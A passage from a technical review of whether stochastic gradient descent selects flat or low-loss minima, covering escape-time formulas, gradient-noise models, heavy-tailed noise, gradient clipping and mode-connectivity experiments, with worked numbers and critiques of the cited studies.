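to its exponent. If that minimum is also sharper by a small fraction ε, the term s/H shrinks to about (1 − ε)s/H, which takes away

(2B/η) · sεΔL/H

The two effects cancel when

δ = sεΔL

If the lower minimum is sharper by more than this, SGD favours the minimum with the higher loss. In the two-well picture, the gap is 0.01 and the barrier is 0.20, so with s = ½ a difference in sharpness of about 10% is enough. If the barrier is 100 times the gap, with the same s, 2% is enough.

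Neither η nor B appears in this condition, so changing the noise level affects how strong the preference is but not which minimum is favored. Under uniform noise, by contrast, lowering D can shift the preference from the flatter minimum to the one with lower loss.

The same arithmetic that gave a ceiling on the effect of a loss gap also applies to sharpness. Suppose the two minima have equal loss, the saddle is as sharp as the sharper minimum, and a run of length t must have a fair chance of leaving that minimum. The odds in favour of the flatter one are then at most about

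(t/τ₀)^(s(H_sharp/H_flat − 1))

where τ₀ is the prefactor of the escape time. With s = ½ and t/τ₀ = 10⁶, a 10% difference in curvature gives odds of about 2, and a factor of two gives about 1,000. A loss gap of one hundredth of the barrier gave at most 1.15 for the same length of run. Within a finite run, then, noise that follows the curvature can select strongly for flatness while it hardly responds to small differences in loss.

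### What the escape experiments measured

Xie and colleagues first tested the formula on a standard ten-dimensional test function with a known saddle position. They then tested it on fully connected networks of depth 2 and width 10, using four small data sets and 100 repeats for each setting. They trained each network for up to 1,000 passes through the data to bring it near a minimum, then counted the steps until it left. The logarithm of the escape rate fell linearly with the batch size, 1/η and the inverse of the sharpness, over escape times of 50 to 100,000 steps.

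The agreement is impressive, but the network experiments counted a run as having escaped once any weight had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value, whether or not the run had crossed a saddle. This boundary grew or shrank with the rescaled loss, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which valleys lie inside it. In a supplementary test, the same laws also held for logistic regression, whose standard loss is convex and so has a single basin and no barrier. These tests measure how long SGD takes to move a given distance up a slope, which is part of an escape but can happen without the run entering another basin.

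The test of sharpness has a further limitation. To make a minimum k times sharper, Xie and colleagues replaced the loss f(θ) with f(√k θ). One step of SGD on the new loss is

θ → θ − η√k ∇f(√k θ)

with the gradient computed on a minibatch. Multiplying through by √k and writing φ for √k θ turns this into

φ → φ − kη ∇f(φ)

which is a step on the original loss with a learning rate of kη. As long as the boundary shrinks to match, the sharpness experiment is therefore the learning-rate experiment under another name, and its result follows from the dependence on η. It doesn't set a sharp minimum and a flat one against each other on the same loss surface, which is the comparison that the selection claim needs.

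### Escape without a stationary distribution

Hikaru Ibayashi and Masaaki Imaizumi objected to two of the assumptions. They doubted that SGD leaves a basin along a straight path, and they pointed out that the number of steps a run needs to reach a stationary distribution can grow with the number of weights. In *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime*, they used the quasi-potential instead, which requires neither assumption. For a basin with a quadratic loss and a covariance close to the Hessian, they obtained a mean exit time of roughly

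exp[ (2B/η) · ΔL/√λ_max ]

where λ_max is the largest curvature at the minimum. Sharp minima are again exponentially easier to leave, though less so than in Xie and colleagues' formula. For the barrier in the table at a curvature of 10, the exponent is about 20 instead of 6.4.

The square root is doubtful because it comes from their version of the action, which contains C^(−½) where the standard one has C⁻¹. With a single weight and constant noise, the standard action gives ΔL/λ_max, in agreement with Xie and colleagues. The result also has an error term that grows with the spread of the curvatures. When some directions are almost flat, as they are in networks, this term approaches a constant times √λ_max. It may then be larger than the main term, in which case the bounds guarantee nothing.

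Ibayashi and Imaizumi's experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on the Avila data, with 100 runs per setting. The exit time depended exponentially on the sharpness under SGD and not at all under uniform noise. They changed the sharpness by the same kind of rescaling, so this experiment doesn't compare different minima of one network either.

All these results concern plain SGD. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Adaptive Inertia* that Adam's adaptive learning rate escapes saddles efficiently but cannot select flat minima as SGD does.

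### From residence times to the end of a run

The share of time a run spends in a valley equals the probability of finding it there at the end only if the run has visited the valleys many times. Xie and colleagues assume this in their proof of the proposition when they set the flows in the two directions equal. In the first row of the table, a run of a million steps would cross about 260 times, so the proposition would apply. In the third row, the run would almost certainly stay in the valley where it began.

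When two minima differ greatly in sharpness, the argument requires only one crossing, out of the sharp basin, because the return takes far longer. But that crossing still has to happen while the noise is strong. Xie and colleagues describe a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128 as common in the final phase of training. With those settings, the barrier of 0.1 at a curvature of 10 gives an exponent of 256 and a wait of about 10¹¹¹ time units.

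In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested when runs change basins. They trained networks on MNIST, saved the weights at many points during a run, and continued from each point with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each continuation descends to the bottom of the basin the run occupied at that point. They compared the resulting networks by which test images each misclassified.

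Continuations from early points ended in different solutions, and those from later points ended in flatter solutions with lower test loss. Continuations from points after a certain time all ended in nearly the same place. In most settings, this freezing happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times for each combination of learning rate and batch size and found that stronger noise delayed the freezing and led to flatter final minima.

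This is better evidence for the view than the escape times, because it compares basins that one network passes through. However, Kramers' calculation does not explain these switches, because it describes a run that has settled at the bottom of a well, and these runs switched basins early, when gradients were large and the barriers were still forming. Some of the increase in flatness also came from weights shifting between layers, which in networks of this type can alter the curvature without changing what the network computes.

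To explain the pattern, Yang and colleagues built a model with two equally deep valleys that become flatter as training proceeds, while the barrier between them rises. At any fixed stage, weaker noise would favour the flatter valley more strongly in the long run. Yet simulated runs ended in the flatter valley more often under stronger noise, which kept them moving until later in training, when the preference for that valley was stronger. Because the valleys are equally deep, the model doesn't test whether more runs would have ended in a valley with slightly lower loss.

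The escape formula also leaves out flat paths. If C ≈ H/B, there is no noise along a direction without curvature, so Xie and colleagues call diffusion along essentially flat paths "ignorable". That conclusion depends on the noise being almost exactly zero. A level path has no barrier to climb, so the time to diffuse along it grows with the square of the distance, not exponentially. With B = 32 and η = 0.1, diffusing a distance of 1 takes about three million steps if the noise variance along the path is a thousandth of the variance in a direction with curvature 1. Crossing the barrier in the last row of the table takes 10²⁹ steps.

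### Noise and curvature in larger networks

The derivation of C ≈ H/B requires a model whose probabilities match the data. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) argue that no trained classifier meets this condition exactly. Each training example has one fixed label, so a perfect match would mean assigning that label a probability of 1, which a standard classifier reaches only with infinitely large weights. Every example's gradient would then be zero, and the noise would disappear. They also note that the two sides of the formula have different units. Measuring the loss in bits instead of natural units multiplies the Hessian by 1.44 but the covariance by 2.08, so the two sides can't be equal in both units.

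Despite this criticism, experiments support the alignment itself. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues examined the 100 directions of largest curvature and found that the noise in different directions was nearly uncorrelated, with an average coefficient of about 0.07, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the covariance. Within a fully connected layer, the noise variance in a direction grew as a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for the mean-square loss and higher for the cross-entropy loss of most classifiers. They prove that the exponent must lie between 1 and 2 wherever such a power law holds.

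A higher power would strengthen the case for flat minima. If the noise grew as H^γ, the same steps would give an exchange rate of δ = γsεΔL, so flatness could make up for up to twice as much loss. But this extrapolates from a law measured across directions at one solution to a comparison between two solutions.

There is still little evidence from modern architectures. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier work had shown the correlation only in simple architectures, and reports it for diffusion models. Both the gradient noise and the sharpness decreased during training. For language models, *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) finds that the noise approximately aligns with the Hessian's eigenvectors in a model with 960 weights, and *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) measures the alignment in a two-layer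 Transformer trained on 1,000 examples. These tests of the covariance don't include escape times.

Alignment between noise and curvature may also depend on the task. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyzes an exactly solvable model in which a continuous set of weights minimizes the loss, and SGD drifts toward the minima where the gradient fluctuates least. When label errors are larger in some output directions than in others, those minima can be arbitrarily sharp, even though much flatter ones exist. SGD favours flat minima in this model only when they also have the weakest gradient noise.

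## The view that real gradient noise escapes by other laws

The relation C ≈ H/B makes the noise depend on the curvature but not on how well the network already fits its data. The exponential law that Xie and colleagues built on this relation also assumes small steps and Gaussian errors. Other researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time, and some of their escape times differ by many orders of magnitude from those the exponential law predicts.

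### Noise that scales with the loss

Mori and colleagues work with the mean-square loss, where one example contributes ℓᵢ = ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)². Here fᵢ is the network's output and yᵢ is the target. The gradient on that example is (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇fᵢ, so a larger error gives a larger gradient. Near a minimum the average gradient is almost zero, and the noise covariance is roughly

C ≈ (1/B) · (1/N) ∑ᵢ 2ℓᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ

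They then assume that the error on an example is uncorrelated with the matrix ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, so that the two factors can be averaged separately. The first averages to L(θ). The second averages to the Hessian H at the minimum, at least as far as its large eigenvalues are concerned. This gives

C(θ) ≈ 2L(θ)H/B

Both sides now have the same units, which was not true of H/B.

Under this formula the noise gets stronger as the run climbs. A change of clock removes the complication. Let a new time u advance at a rate equal to the current loss, so that du = L(θ)dt. Dividing both the drift and the noise variance by L gives

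dθ = −∇ log L(θ) du + (2ηH/B)^½ dW

On the new clock, the run has constant noise and moves on the landscape log L. Along an escape path with curvature h, the noise strength is ηh/B, and Kramers' exponential turns into a power:

exp(−[log L_s − log L*] · B/(ηh)) = (L_s/L*)^(−B/(ηh))

where L_s is the loss at the saddle and L* the loss at the minimum. The one-weight quasi-potential, Q = 2∫L′/C dθ, leads to the same exponent if C is 2Lh/B.

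The full escape rate is

√(h|h_s|)/(2π) · (L_s/L*)^(−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2))

where h_s is the negative curvature at the saddle and n is the number of large curvatures at the minimum. The term n/2 appears because the noise is stronger at the saddle than at the bottom. Runs spread out more there, and each of the n − 1 other directions widens the pass by a factor of √(L_s/L*).

In the table, the barrier height is always 0.20, with B = 32, η = 0.1, n = 1 and a curvature of magnitude 10 at both the minimum and the saddle.

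| Loss at the minimum | Loss at the saddle | Ratio | Mean wait in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.20 | 1.07 | 50 |
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 2,400 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 21 | 6 × 10⁴³ |

The wait in the first row is too short for a weak-noise formula to be reliable. The exponential law of Xie and colleagues gives 2.3 million steps in every row because it depends on the difference between the two losses, not their ratio.

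As the loss at the minimum approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit and the escape rate falls to zero. When the mean-square loss is zero, the network's output equals the target on every example, so the gradient is zero on every batch and SGD can't move. A formula with a fixed noise strength would wrongly predict occasional escapes from such a minimum.

The exponent changes sign when n exceeds 2(B/(ηh) + 1), which is 66 for the numbers in the table. Mori and colleagues conclude that minima with more large curvatures than this are unstable, and that SGD therefore favours minima with few of them. The escape formula can't establish this by itself, because it assumes η/B is close to zero, and the threshold goes to infinity as η/B goes to zero. They find independent support in the simpler case of linear regression with equal curvatures, where the long-run density of the weights is proportional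 to L^(−φ), with φ = 1 + B/(ηh). In n dimensions, such a density has a finite total only if n is less than 2φ, which is the same threshold.

### What the power-law experiments measured

A small test supported the assumption about uncorrelated errors. Mori and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to separate even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They compared the eigenvalues of the exact and approximate matrices at the start of training, after 50 passes through the data and after 500. The two sets agreed except for extremely small eigenvalues.

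They then tracked the loss and the noise in a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on, because the gradients of the network's output were still changing too.

The evidence for the escape rate itself is weaker. One test used linear regression, which has a single minimum and no barrier. The other used a network with one hidden layer of 10 units, first trained until the loss levelled off at about 0.035. Both tests measured how long the loss took to rise above a chosen multiple of its value at the minimum, and treated that level as the saddle. The paper justifies this substitution with a result for uniform noise.

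The waiting time did grow as a power of the multiple, and in linear regression the exponent also changed with the number of dimensions as predicted. For the network, the largest curvature was 95.6, and the theory matched the measurements when n, the number of large eigenvalues, was set to 9. The paper describes a value of about 10 as reasonable based on the list of eigenvalues, but its own formula for n gives 12.7. At a learning rate of 0.01 and the paper's batch size of 10, raising n from 9 to 12.7 would lower the predicted exponent from 7.0 to 5.1, so the choice of n affects how good the fit looks.

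These tests support the claim that SGD climbs more slowly where the loss is low, but they don't show a network crossing into another basin at the predicted rate.

### Cross-entropy and language models

Language models use the same cross-entropy loss as most classifiers, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the correct label. On ordinary text this loss stays well above zero, because even a perfect model can't predict the next token with certainty.

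Mori and colleagues give a rough argument that noise should be proportional to the loss for other loss functions too. Suppose a network already fits most of its N examples and M remain. Only those M contribute much to the loss or the noise, so both are proportional to M/N. Their experiments with cross-entropy on the same image data showed this proportionality in the middle of training, though less clearly than for the mean-square loss. When the loss became small, the noise fell as the square of the loss. The one-weight quasi-potential then depends on 1/L* − 1/L_s, so near zero loss the wait would grow exponentially with 1/L*, even faster than under the power law.

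The argument fits an image classifier much better than a language model. Many tokens remain uncertain however good the model is, so text can't be split into tokens the model has learned and tokens it hasn't. This uncertainty adds to the loss without adding noise in proportion. If a model predicts the correct probabilities, the gradient of its loss with respect to its output scores is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the correct token. The expected squared length of this vector, which measures the noise at the output, is 1 − ∑p². If two tokens are equally likely, the loss is 0.69 and the expected squared length is 0.5. If a thousand are equally likely, the loss is ten times as high, at 6.9, but the expected squared length only about doubles, to 0.999.

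Even if the power law did hold for a language model, it would be hard to tell from an exponential. When the barrier is low compared with the loss, log(L_s/L*) is close to ΔL/L*, and the escape factor becomes

exp(−ΔL · B/(ηhL*))

This is Kramers' exponential with noise strength ηhL*/B. For a minimum with loss 2.0 and a saddle with loss 2.1, the approximation changes the exponent by about 2%. The ratio of losses matters only when the loss is close to zero, for instance when a model has memorized a small training set.

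### Steps of finite length

The diffusion is least accurate at large learning rates. In a bowl with curvature k and constant noise variance C, one step is

x → (1 − ηk)x + ηξ

The variance V of the weight settles where one more step leaves it unchanged, so V = (1 − ηk)²V + η²C. Solving this gives

V = ηC / (k(2 − ηk))

The continuous theory gives a variance of ηC/(2k), which is the true variance multiplied by 1 − ηk/2. The true variance is therefore twice the continuous prediction when ηk is 1, and ten times when it is 1.8. When ηk reaches 2, the variance becomes infinite and the run leaves the bowl without needing a rare sequence of noise. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* derives this result for any number of weights, and simulations of 10,000 runs agree with it across the stable range. Momentum of strength μ can extend that range, up to ηk = 2(1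 + μ).

The same work corrects the exponential escape law. For the lower part of the climb, the term s/H_ae in the exponent becomes

s(1 − ηH_ae/2)/H_ae

Multiplying by 2BΔL/η shows that the exponent falls by exactly sBΔL. This correction does not depend on the learning rate or the curvature, so finite steps speed up escape from sharp and flat minima by about the same factor, e^(sBΔL). With B = 32, ΔL = 0.1 and s = ½, that factor is about 5.

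The prefactor also rises somewhat for sharp minima. For a curvature of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the exponential law gave a wait of 3,800 steps for this barrier, and the corrected law gives about 550. For a curvature of 1, the correction reduces the wait from 4 × 10²⁹ steps to 8 × 10²⁸. The correction for finite steps therefore matters when a run could almost cross the barrier anyway.

The experimental support is good within a single basin, where the average rise in loss over 50,000 runs started at the minimum matched the discrete formula and exceeded the continuous one. The support is less decisive for the escape rate. In that test, the loss was multiplied by a factor r, and the escape rate was measured relative to the curvature at the saddle. The continuous formula predicts no change in this relative rate, while the discrete formula predicts an increase. The measured rate did increase,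 but the discrete curve fitted the data only after it was multiplied by an empirical constant.

The prediction of no change also depends on C = H/B holding at every r. With real minibatches, multiplying the loss by r multiplies the covariance by r², which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by r. The continuous theory would then also predict faster escape, so a rising escape rate alone doesn't prove that finite steps are responsible.

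### Rare large jumps

With Gaussian noise, a run has to climb the barrier through many small errors. If a single error can be very large, it may carry the run straight into the next basin.

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that minibatch noise is heavy-tailed. They model it with α-stable distributions, which arise from a version of the central limit theorem that covers sums of variables with infinite variance. The *tail index* α is at most 2, where the distribution is Gaussian. When α is below 2, the density falls off like 1/|x|^(1+α) for large |x|, so the variance is infinite and large values are far more common than under a Gaussian.

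The continuous process for such noise is Lévy motion, which makes sudden jumps. For a basin that extends a distance a on either side of its minimum, Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019), in *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, cite the mean exit time

(α/2) · (a/ε)^α

where ε is the size of the noise and is small. Jumps longer than a happen at a rate of (2/α)(ε/a)^α, and the exit time is the inverse of that rate. In other words, the run waits for one jump that is long enough. The height of the barrier doesn't appear, because the run never climbs it.

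With α = 1.2 and a basin 100 times as wide as the noise amplitude, escape takes about 150 time units. Halving the amplitude raises this to about 350. Under Gaussian noise, halving the amplitude quarters D and so quadruples the exponent. An exponent of 10 would become 40, making the escape time about 10¹³ times longer.

Width also determines where the run spends its time. For two wells, the long-run ratio of time spent in each is the ratio of their widths, measured from minimum to hump, raised to the power α. When α is 1.1, the run spends about 2.1 times as long in a well that is twice as wide as the other, however deep either well is.

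Şimşekli and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and estimated α for the gradient noise every 100 steps. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the estimate was between 1.1 and 1.2. In convolutional networks large enough to perform well, it settled between 1.0 and 1.1. Increasing the batch size barely changed the estimate, although the ordinary central limit theorem implies that the noise should be closer to Gaussian with larger batches.

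The estimates also changed early in training. In a nine-layer network, α fell for roughly the first 1,000 steps, and accuracy changed abruptly when α reached its lowest value. Şimşekli and colleagues take this as evidence that SGD crosses barriers at the very start, but acknowledge that the run may only have reached a better part of the same basin.

The theory describes a continuous process, and discrete steps could behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the exit times of the two processes agree if the learning rate is small enough. Their proof needs some Gaussian noise in addition to the jumps. In tests on MNIST networks with ordinary minibatch noise, they measured the time until the weights had moved a distance of 1 from a trained solution. Exit times at larger learning rates departed further from the small-step reference, and the error grew faster in wider and deeper networks.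 These tests measure the effect of step length, but they don't show that the exits came from jumps or that the run entered another basin.

### Whether the tails are real

Xie and colleagues object to how the tail index was estimated. At each measurement, Şimşekli and colleagues pooled the noise from every weight and every batch and treated the values as draws from a single distribution. Escape theories, however, depend on the distribution of the noise in a single weight across batches. Xie and colleagues argue that this noise looks Gaussian, and that pooling noise from weights with very different variances produces the heavy tails.

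An invented example illustrates their explanation. Suppose the noise in every weight is exactly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 30 in 1% of the weights and 1 in the rest. The estimator compares the typical size of a single entry with that of a sum of K entries. For independent entries from one α-stable distribution, the sum is larger by a factor of K^(1/α), which is √K in the Gaussian case. In a block of 1,000 entries with ten noisy ones, the sum has a standard deviation of about 100, while a typical entry has a size of about 1. The ratio is roughly 1000^0.66, so the estimator returns an α of about 1.5 although no weight has heavy-tailed noise.

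Correlation between weights can lower the estimate further. If all the entries in a block were equal, their sum would be K times each entry, and the estimated index would be 1. The gradients for the weights in one layer come from the same batch, so estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 don't rule out Gaussian noise.

Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019) had already dealt with part of this problem in *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, an extended version of the original work. They call a single index for all weights a simplification, and add separate estimates for each layer and a statistical test of whether the noise is α-stable. Separate estimates remove the differences in variance between layers but still pool the weights within each layer.

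They also cite a result that makes the question of averages less important. If the noise is weak enough and its tail index varies by direction, the smallest index determines the exit time. A few heavy-tailed directions would then be enough to determine it, even if the noise in most weights were Gaussian.

Their histogram of the length of the whole noise vector answers the objection better, because it takes one value per batch and so does not pool weights. The first version mistakenly combined noise from all stages of training. In the corrected version, the lengths look Gaussian at the first step but have a heavy tail by the last. The histogram is compared with isotropic Gaussian noise, which has equal variance in every direction and whose length hardly varies in high dimensions. Anisotropic Gaussian noise would also produce a wider spread of lengths, so the histogram is stronger evidence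 against isotropic Gaussian noise than against Gaussian noise in general.

A finite data set has finitely many batches, so at any given weights there is a largest possible gradient, and the variance of the noise is finite. Real noise can follow an α-stable law only up to that size. The dispute is therefore about whether jumps as long as the width of a basin ever occur, which an estimate of α alone doesn't settle.

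### Clipped steps

Many training runs use *gradient clipping*, which shortens any gradient longer than a set length. Clipping rules out very long jumps, so a run may need several shorter jumps in quick succession to leave a basin.

Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise*, work out the consequences when no step can be longer than b. If the nearest edge of the basin is a distance r from the minimum, the run needs at least l = ⌈r/b⌉ jumps, where the brackets mean rounding up. For noise with a tail index α above 1, the number of steps to escape grows as

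(1/η)^(1 + l(α − 1))

The exponent follows from how quickly the slope pulls the run back. A jump of length b needs an error of about b/η, which has a probability of order η^α in any one step. The next jump must come before the run slides back to the bottom, which takes about 1/η steps, so its probability is of order η^(α−1). Each further jump multiplies the probability by the same factor.

With α = 1.5 and η = 0.001, and ignoring constants, a run takes about 30,000 steps to leave a basin that requires one jump, a million steps if it requires two, and 30 million if it requires three. Clipping greatly delays the exit from wide basins but hardly affects the exit from narrow ones. Wang and colleagues prove that as the learning rate shrinks, a long enough run spends almost all its time in the basins that require the most jumps to leave, provided that typical jumps connect all the basins in both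 directions.

Their simulation used a curve with four minima, two of them sharp. The run never left its starting basin under light-tailed noise but visited all four basins under heavy-tailed noise. When clipping was added to the heavy-tailed case, the run almost entirely avoided the two sharp minima.

These results assume that the noise is heavy-tailed and has the same distribution everywhere. Wang and colleagues note that the noise in many deep learning settings appears to be light-tailed, so for their tests on image classifiers they proposed an algorithm that inflates the tail. Because such tests measure the effects of added jumps, they can't establish that ordinary SGD makes those jumps.

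The theorem also keeps b fixed while the learning rate shrinks. Clipping usually limits the gradient to some length c, so the longest step is ηc. With c = 1 and η = 0.001, a run needs at least 1,000 steps to travel a distance of 1, even if they all point the same way. The number of jumps needed to escape grows as 1/η, so the formula gives an escape time that again grows at least exponentially with 1/η. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but the calculation suggests that ordinary clipping would remove most of the advantage of heavy tails.

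### Two minima that differ slightly in loss

Under the power law, the long-run odds in favour of the lower of two minima with equal curvatures are

(L_high/L_low)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

For losses of 0.30 and 0.29 and the other numbers in the earlier table, the odds are 3.0. The exponential law gives 1.9. A finite run is subject to the same kind of ceiling as before, with logarithms of the loss in place of the loss itself:

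odds ≲ (t/τ₀)^(log(L_high/L_low) / log(L_s/L_high))

The table compares this ceiling with the one for an ordinary barrier, for a run with t/τ₀ = 10⁶.

| Losses at the two minima | Loss at the saddle | Ceiling, ordinary barrier | Ceiling, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.000 and 1.999 | 2.100 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.300 and 0.290 | 0.500 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 0.100 | 1.15 | 12 |

In the last row, the gap is tiny compared with the barrier, but one minimum has half the loss of the other. Under the power law, SGD can respond to that relative difference, but odds of 12 require B/(ηh) to be about 3.5. A stable run needs ηh below 2, so the batch could contain no more than seven examples. At a batch size of 32, the run would have to overcome a factor of at least 50¹⁶, or about 10²⁷, and would never leave the worse minimum. At the higher losses typical of language modelling, the two laws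 set almost the same ceiling.

Finite steps don't raise it either. If s and the curvatures are the same on both sides, the correction shrinks the exponents for the barrier and the gap by the same fraction, so escapes happen sooner and the preference for the lower minimum weakens.

Under heavy-tailed noise, a run may jump between basins many times within a realistic number of steps, even when the barriers are high. But in the weak-noise limit, the probability that it ends in a given basin depends only on the basins' widths, so lowering one minimum by δ without moving the hump does not change that probability.

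## The view that a run settles into its basin early

The escape laws in the last two sections describe a run that waits at the bottom of a well. On a third view, the waiting time hardly matters, because early training determines which basin the run ends in and later noise doesn't move it out. The freezing that Yang and colleagues observed on MNIST fits this view. For larger networks, the main evidence comes from experiments that copy a partly trained network and train the copies separately.

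### Splitting a run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for k steps and then made two copies of each. They trained both copies to the end, giving each its own data order and its own random alterations of the images. They then measured the error rate along the straight line between the final weights θ_A and θ_B:

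θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α from 0 to 1

The barrier on this line is the highest error along it minus the average error of the two ends. Frankle and colleagues measured the error at 30 values of α and averaged the barrier over three initializations and three data orders. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the barrier was less than 2 percentage points. This is usually called *linear mode connectivity*, where "mode" means a minimum.

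Copies that separated at step 0 had identical initial weights, yet the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, where it rose by less than one point. Copies that separated later had lower barriers between them, and in every network, copies that separated late enough stayed connected.

| Network | Data set | Copies connected from | Share of training |
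|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test error. Training error gives the same result for the three smaller networks, but by that measure ResNet-50 becomes stable later, and Inception-v3 doesn't become stable at any split point tested.

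A late split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps from every split point, restarting the learning-rate schedule each time. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. A falling learning rate can't explain the result either. In the standard schedule for ResNet-20, the learning rate stays at its initial value until step 32,000, so copies that separated at step 2,000 trained under different noise for 30,000 steps before the rate fell, and they were still connected at the end. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and again finds that the loss along the line between the copies falls as the split moves later.

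This pattern is hard to reconcile with frequent escapes. If runs crossed barriers many times before the end of training, a run's position at step 2,000 would have no effect on where it finished, and copies made late would end in different basins as often as copies made early. A single basin that attracted nearly every run would not explain the pattern either, because the early copies would also have ended up in it.

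The experiment is much less informative about longer runs. If each copy leaves its region at rate 1/τ, the probability that none of nine independent copies leaves during the remaining time t is exp(−9t/τ), which falls below 5% when τ is less than about 3t. The data therefore imply only that the mean escape time is at least about three times the rest of the run. The result would look the same if the mean escape time were 10⁴⁰ steps, or if it were short enough that a copy would usually escape in a run ten times longer.

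### What a straight line can show

Low loss along the straight line between two networks is strong evidence that no high barrier separates them, because the line is itself a low-loss path. High loss along the line is much weaker evidence of a barrier, since a curved path may avoid it. For example, the two-weight loss L = (x² + y² − 1)² is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the centre, where the loss is 1, but a run could follow the circle without any increase in loss. The straight line therefore gives only an upper bound on the barrier height ΔL.

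Early copies may lie in the same basin despite the straight-line barriers between them. Frankle and colleagues expect curved low-loss paths to connect all their networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically requires either a shared early trajectory or a rearrangement of one network's units.

Many researchers in this field use "basin" for a linearly connected region of low loss, which can contain more than one minimum, so a run can settle into a basin early and still reach the lower of two nearby minima inside it. A threshold of 2 percentage points is coarse compared with a small loss gap, and two minima with a gap of 0.001 and a barrier of 0.003 could easily count as one region. For a run with t/τ₀ = 10⁶, the ceiling derived earlier would allow odds of up to 100 to 1 in favour of the lower minimum.

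### Changing one weight

The copies in the splitting experiment receive different noise from the split until the end, so the result doesn't separate the network's sensitivity at step k from the effect of later noise. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the differences in later noise by training two copies on the same batches in the same order and altering one copy once, at a chosen time. Without the alteration, the copies remained exactly equal.

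They measured the size of each alteration relative to the network's initial weights, so 0.01 means about 1% of the weights' overall size. One type of alteration was an extra gradient step on a random batch, rescaled to the chosen size. The other was Gaussian noise with the same relative spread across layers as the initial weights.

At the end of training, they compared the two networks in four ways:

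- The distance between their weights.
- The barrier in training loss on the straight line between them.
- The same barrier after reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other.
- The difference between their internal representations of the same images, measured as an angle (*angular CKA*). An angle of zero means that the representations match, and π/2 means that they are unrelated.

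For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, an extra gradient step of size 0.0001 at initialization reliably produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight at this scale was enough, even though the change was smaller than the rounding differences between runs on ordinary hardware. The same alterations had much less effect by 0.5% of the way through training, when the learning rate was still rising from zero during *warm-up*. Halfway through training, only an alteration of 10% of the initial size produced a barrier.

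The standard explanation for such sensitivity is that small differences grow exponentially. If d is a small difference between the copies, one step of gradient descent changes it to

d → (I − ηH)d

where I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with curvature −1 and at a learning rate of 0.1, the difference grows by 10% per step, or ten-thousandfold in 97 steps. But the distances and barriers that Kwok and colleagues measured did not grow exponentially over training, so this linear approximation doesn't account for the whole divergence.

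At initialization, the direction of the alteration mattered little, and both Gaussian noise and an extra gradient step of the same size produced high barriers. Later, networks withstood the noise better than the gradient step. This matters for escape because minibatch noise pushes the weights in gradient directions.

The two copies seem to have learned somewhat different functions, rather than the same solution with its hidden units in a different order. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the network's output, so every minimum has a huge number of equivalents. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units with a standard matching algorithm, and the barriers did not fall. The algorithm may have missed a better order, but it does somewhat reduce barriers between networks with unrelated initial weights. The copies' representations also differed more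 when the barrier was higher, by a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the units.

A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network made training more stable, but together they didn't remove the barriers caused by alterations at initialization. The effect of batch size is unclear. The main text of *The Butterfly Effect* reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, while an appendix reports the reverse for both. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) agrees with the main text on batch size. It summarizes earlier work as showing that large batches and small learning rates counteract the effects of SGD noise.

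Stability under a single large perturbation is good evidence that the region around the run is wide. It is weaker evidence that the run will stay there, because escape requires only one unlikely series of gradient errors among the many that occur over the rest of training.

### Observations along the trajectory

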